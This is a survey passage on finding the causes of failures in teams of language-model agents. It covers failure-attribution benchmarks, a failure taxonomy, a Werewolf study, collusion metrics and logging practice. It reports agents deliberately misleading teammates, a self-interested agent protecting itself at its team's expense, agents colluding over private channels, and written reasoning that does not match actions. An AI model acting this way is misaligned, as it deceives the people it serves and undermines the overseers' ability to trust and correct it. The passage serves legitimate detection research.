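Delegation can also pass through several agents, as when a traveller's assistant books a car through a fleet manager's software. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models such chains by recording, for each agent, the party that delegated to it directly and the person it ultimately serves. The cost of delegation is the gap between the agent's objective and that person's welfare.

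Individual alignment can be calculated for every link in the same way. Because it is based on distance, the shortfall over the whole chain is at most the sum of the links' shortfalls. If the assistant has an alignment of 0.9 with the traveller, and the car has an alignment of 0.9 with the assistant, the car's alignment with the traveller is at least 0.8. It could be 1 if the second distortion happens to undo the first. The score at the end of the chain therefore isn't enough to confirm that every link is sound or to identify which link to repair.

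The other main restriction is that delegation games are one-shot, so each agent makes a single choice and principals cannot step in once the game has begun. Sourbut and colleagues leave games with many steps to future work. An analyst could treat whole policies as the choices, estimate the agents' payoffs by simulation, as in an empirical payoff matrix, and then score the same runs by each principal's preferences. The resulting scores would cover only the policies in the matrix. Once those policies exist, the alignment scores would require no new training, whereas researchers estimate the self-interest level by changing the agents' rewards and retraining them.

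## Finding the cause in teams of language-model agents

An investigator can usually learn more about a team of language-model agents than about a robot swarm. The investigator can read each agent's *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do, and the messages the agents exchange in ordinary language. The operator can often rerun the team from any point in the log with one prompt or one agent changed.

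Reading the prompts of the retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents side by side, for example, would reveal the conflict before either agent placed an order. But the investigator needs the prompts the agents received, because in many teams one agent writes instructions for the others. A user may ask for a cheap and convenient hotel, and a planning agent may pass only "cheap" to one agent and only "convenient" to another. Those instructions can conflict even though no person wrote them.

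Replays also need to be repeated, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the original team succeeds in 8 of 20 replays. One success after replacing an agent would be weak evidence that the agent caused the failure, since the original team succeeds about 40% of the time anyway, but 18 successes in 20 replays would be strong evidence.

Agents' own explanations are less reliable evidence of the cause than their prompts. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 language models on 24 games in which the players' interests only partly overlap, with separate scores for behaviour, written reasoning and communication with other players. In the hardest games, which involve hidden roles and private information, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale averaged 94 for reasoning, 78 for behaviour and 58 for communication. Human players were much more consistent across the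 three. Some agents cooperated while their written reasoning was opportunistic, which a measure of cooperation alone would miss.

An agent's written reasoning can also leave out or misstate what led to an action. It is useful evidence about the objective the agent pursued, but the investigator still has to compare it with what the agent did.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Failure attribution* means working out from the log of a failed run which agent was responsible and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal definition and built a test set called Who&When. They call a mistake a *decisive error* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the team succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest one.

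Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for a particular question, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The questions require work such as searching the web or reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

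The researchers then had language models judge the logs. One method showed the judge the whole log at once, another showed it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and a third had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One's logs, no method named the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

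Some of that success would come from luck. *POIROT* (2026) used 121 logs from the teams that the algorithm had assembled, with 23 logs from teams of two agents, 89 from teams of three and nine from teams of four. Choosing an agent at random would be right in 36% of these cases ((23/2 + 89/3 + 9/4)/121), and in 20% of cases for a team of five. The judges did better than chance, but an operator who repaired the agent they named would often have repaired the wrong one.

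### Errors that the team could still correct

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If another agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the mistake is not decisive until that agent misses it.

Suppose a research agent reports a false date at step 3, a checking agent approves it at step 5, and a writing agent publishes it at step 7. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the research agent is responsible, because a correct date at step 3 would have led to success. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is responsible, because the team could have recovered until step 5. The second answer requires knowing the agents' assignments, because the approval at step 5 is a missed duty only if that agent had been told to check facts.

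Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems for TraceElephant, a benchmark released in April 2026. One system is a single coding agent, whose planning and tool-use modules they treat as separate components. Unlike Who&When, TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it produced. They had found that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the agents' outputs alone.

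The table compares the first results with those for a judge that could search TraceElephant's logs.

| Evidence available to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best scores in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full logs and replays | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The two benchmarks use different runs, so comparing their scores doesn't measure progress directly. But when judges are given only the agents' outputs, the TraceElephant scores are close to those of 2025, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better records. Replaying runs from suspect steps raised step accuracy by three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 logs. For all these figures, the judges were given the correct answer to the team's task. Without it, they named the right step in 27.6% of cases,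 even with replays.

Early errors are particularly hard to find in some systems. On Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant, step accuracy was 52% for failures in the last third of the log but only 8% for those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no effects until the agents have spent many steps carrying it out.

### Later scores

In tests from October 2026, it was still difficult to identify the step that caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. A language model that screened the Who&When logs directly identified the right step in 19% of Magentic-One's logs and 29% of the rest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent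 benefit from larger models. In one family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was less accurate on the shorter logs than one with 0.5 billion.

Expert labels are slow to produce and often uncertain, so some researchers now create failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they know where each failure began.

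Inserting an error can leave other clues, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a group of these runs from an agent that plays text games. The insertion had left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes Who&When Pro's single-agent runs from its tests because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. Some of those high scores may come from such clues rather than from an ability to diagnose failures.

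### One task for the whole team

These benchmarks assume that all the agents share one task. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both give each run a single label, success or failure, and look for the agent that caused the failure. Who&When Pro contains no assignments that are impossible to complete together, because every run succeeded before somebody inserted an error. *CoEvo-RSI* trains its attribution system only on runs that contain a single error. High scores on such data show that a judge can locate mistakes, but not that it can detect a conflict between assignments.

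Suppose a team of agents has to book a hotel for a conference. The finance department has told a budget agent to reject anything above $150 a night, and the traveller has told a location agent to reject anything more than 500 metres from the venue. Only two hotels have rooms. One costs $220 and is 200 metres away, and the other costs $110 and is three kilometres away. A booking agent proposes the nearer hotel, which the budget agent rejects. The booking agent then proposes the cheaper one, which the location agent rejects, and the run ends without a booking.

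If success means booking any room, an annotator could count both rejections as mistakes, since reversing either would produce a booking. The earliest decisive error would then be the budget agent's. If the booking agent had proposed the hotels in the opposite order, the annotator would blame the location agent instead, although both agents followed their instructions. If success means satisfying both limits, no change to any agent's behaviour would make the run succeed, so it has no decisive error.

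A judge that must always name an agent cannot give the right answer when conflicting assignments caused the failure. Researchers could test whether judges recognize such failures by including runs with conflicting assignments and allowing "no agent" as an answer. Some researchers already question whether each failure has a single explanation. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and *RecordRoute* (2026) lists newer benchmarks that study ambiguous attributions. But accepting several possible culprits still doesn't allow for a failure in which every agent did its job.

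### What "inter-agent misalignment" covers

Investigators can also classify failures by type. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in three categories. According to *ToMAS* (2026), it is based on 1,642 annotated runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. One category is the "inter-agent misalignment" that appears in reviews of language-model teams. *ToMAS* describes it as a failure to coordinate that happens because agents don't correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions.

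The category contains six types. The shares below come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), and the last column lists possible causes of each type.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% | Capability failure |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Capability failure |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Capability failure or individual misalignment |
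| Withholding information | 0.8% | Any of the three causes |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Any of the three causes |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Capability failure or individual misalignment |

The six types of inter-agent misalignment together account for 32.3% of failures. None of them describes a conflict between assignments, although such a conflict could lead an agent to withhold information or ignore a request. But *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) includes "conflicting objectives" in its summary of the category. Readers who rely on that summary could mistake a large share of these failures for evidence of conflicting assignments.

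Two types of failure are closest to individual misalignment: disobeying the task specification (11.8% of failures) and disobeying the role specification (1.5%). Both are in another category, which *LumiMAS* (2025) calls specification issues. Neither establishes misalignment, since an agent may break an instruction because it forgot or misunderstood it. An investigator therefore needs the individual types rather than the category totals, and a record of why the annotator chose them. A failure may also need more than one label, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several because a failure's causes can interact.

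### A misaligned player in Werewolf

Researchers can test for individual misalignment more directly by giving one agent a different objective. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues did this in *Even More Deception* (July 2026), using Werewolf, a game of hidden roles.

Each game has eight players. Two are Werewolves, who try to eliminate a player each night. The other six are the Village team, made up of four ordinary Villagers, a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. During the day, the surviving players talk and then vote in secret on whom to exile. The Village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win when as many Werewolves as Village players remain.

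The researchers changed one player's objective but not its role. An *individualistic* player tried only to stay alive, whatever happened to its team. A *malevolent* player tried to make its own team lose. In the comparison games, called *benevolent*, every player tried to help its team win. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. The Werewolves could not eliminate the player under study on the first night, so that player always had a chance to affect the debate.

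The Village won 70.75% of games on average when every player was benevolent. A malevolent player on the Village team significantly reduced that rate for every model and role. The rate fell most, by 57 percentage points, when the Seer was malevolent. The Seer has private information that others tend to trust, so it can do great damage by lying about it.

An individualistic player reduced the Village's win rate by an average of 13.75 points, although the fall was statistically significant in only one of the twelve combinations of model and Village role. Thirty games are too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. The significant result came from a Doctor based on Qwen, which protected itself 38% of the time instead of 5.7%, leaving its teammates more exposed on those nights. Even so, Fauchard and colleagues found that individualistic players on the Village team did not survive significantly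 more often.

### Why the other players did not notice

The misaligned players changed what they wrote in private much more than what they told the group. Fauchard and colleagues converted the players' written reasoning and public statements into numerical representations of their meaning and used an algorithm to group them. The reasoning separated fairly cleanly by objective, except that individualistic and benevolent Werewolves were hard to tell apart. The public statements overlapped heavily. Malevolent players also voted differently, but the votes were secret, and the other players' votes against them hardly changed.

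The clear separation in the reasoning may overstate how well this method would work elsewhere. The researchers wrote the new objectives into the players' prompts, and some players repeated them, saying for instance that their only aim was to survive. An agent that acquired an objective during training would have no such instruction to repeat.

The researchers also required every player to say, twice in each day's debate, whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning a player whose true objective differed from the usual one for its role. They explained both kinds of Rogue and told the players that a Werewolf hiding its identity was not one. For every model, role and objective, the players who were not misaligned answered that there was no Rogue more than 90% of the time.

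A lie is weaker evidence of a misaligned agent in Werewolf, where two of the eight players are supposed to lie, than in a team whose members should all cooperate. Suppose Werewolves and a malevolent Villager each mislead the group in 60% of debates, while honest players do so by mistake in 15%. An honest Villager faces two Werewolves, one malevolent Villager and four honest players. In an average debate, 1.2 Werewolves, 0.6 malevolent Villagers and 0.6 honest players mislead the group, so the probability that a player who does so is the malevolent Villager is 0.6/2.4, or 25%. If the two Werewolves were honest players instead, the probability would be 0.6/1.5, or 40%.

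A Village loss is also weak evidence of a misaligned player, because the teams' objectives conflict by design and the Village sometimes loses without one. With Qwen, the Village lost 30% of the benevolent games and 67% of those with a malevolent Villager. If one game in ten had such a Villager, a Village loss would raise the probability that the game had one from 10% to only about 20% (0.067/(0.067 + 0.27)).

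An investigator who has the list of roles has a great advantage over the players. A Werewolf that votes to exile the Seer is following its assigned objective, but a Villager that does so knowing the Seer's role may be misaligned. A Villager can also vote that way because a Werewolf has fooled it, so a single vote is weak evidence. Comparing many games with and without the suspect's changed objective, as Fauchard and colleagues did, is much more informative and works like a replacement test.

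### Collusion that leaves the total unchanged

Agents can also collude to depart from their assignments. *Colosseum* measures the effect of this collusion by regret, the shortfall from the best joint reward. Calculating regret requires an explicit shared objective. The paper also measures *coalition advantage*, which compares how much agents inside and outside the suspected group could each have gained by changing only their own choices, and is positive when the outsiders could have gained more.

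Overall regret can miss a group that benefits itself without reducing the joint reward, as it did with some groups in the simulated hospital. Suppose four agents divide four shifts, two worth 4 points and two worth 1. The total is 10 however they divide the shifts, so regret is always 0. If the same two agents take the better shifts every week, they earn four times as much as the others. Coalition advantage may also miss this pair. If an agent earns nothing by choosing a shift that another has taken, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, so the advantage is 0. A record of each agent's earnings would show the pattern but, like the coercion index, would not show whether anyone had assigned the shifts that way.

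*Colosseum* therefore examines messages as well as outcomes, but the two often don't match. Some agents discussed colluding and then took ordinary actions, while other groups gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

In one test, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence of unprompted collusion because about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, which could help them even if they didn't intend to collude. When the agents were told to benefit their own group, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, which is hard to attribute to chance.

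### Good results from poor teamwork

A team can also produce good results even though its members barely work together, which Jang and Kim (2026) call *illusory coordination* in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*. They studied systems that learn from examples which roles their agents should have and which agents should message which others. They tested each team on questions from six fields, including law, science and mathematics.

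To see whether the agents kept to distinct roles, they calculated

role alignment = similarity to own role × (1 − average similarity to other agents' outputs)

The first term compares an agent's output with its role description, using numerical representations of their meaning. If an agent scores 0.6 for similarity to its role and 0.3 for similarity to the other agents' answers, its role alignment is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.42. If all the agents give nearly the same answer, and similarity to the other agents' answers rises to 0.9, role alignment falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.06.

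A second metric, *connection significance*, estimates whether agents use one another's messages. Each message gets a weight based on how closely the recipient's output resembles it, compared with how closely the output resembles the other messages, the recipient's role and the original question. A language model then judges whether each message is useful. The metric adds the weights of useful messages and subtracts those of unhelpful ones, so an agent that receives a useful message with a weight of 0.3 and an unhelpful one with a weight of 0.2 scores 0.1.

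A team trained on legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% answered by a team trained on science. But the legal team's role alignment on science questions was only 22% of its value on legal ones. From this, So and colleagues conclude that the individual models were strong enough to answer without the intended teamwork. In all six fields, the correlation between accuracy and either metric was between −0.10 and 0.13.

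The weak correlation could also mean that the metrics don't measure collaboration well. For example, a correct physics calculation may not resemble the description of a physicist's role. Giving the agents roles learned in other fields lowered accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points, so the roles mattered. Changing the connections had a smaller effect, from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 3. Comparisons like these are better evidence of what a team needs than the similarity scores alone.

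*Beyond Task Success* measures teamwork from agents' actions in a cooking game, where two agents coordinate by exchanging messages. It checks for unnecessary actions, slow responses to requests, unhelpful messages and performance that depends heavily on the partner. In some layouts, either agent could finish the task alone, so the researchers could test whether working together saved effort. Teams often completed the task despite repeating work, leaving requests unanswered or needing corrections from a program that checked their actions.

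These metrics can reveal a problem before the task fails, but they can't identify its cause. Two agents may duplicate each other's work because their prompts contain the same task, and an agent may ignore a request because it was instructed to put other work first.

### What to log and vary

- Save each agent's assigned objective, including the full prompt it received and who wrote it. Check whether any outcome could satisfy all the assignments at once.
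- Record each agent's own payoff as well as the group's total, and score it against that agent's assignment.
- Keep the messages, private actions and results from tools, together with what each agent could see when it acted. Save any written reasoning, but compare it with the agent's actions.
- Replay the run with one agent at a time replaced by a reference agent that has the same assignment. Repeat each version often enough to rule out chance, and try replacing several agents together if no single replacement helps.
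- Replay the run with the original agents and one assignment changed. If faithful replacements also fail to book a hotel, but raising the budget limit to $220 produces a booking that suits the traveller, the two original limits were in conflict.
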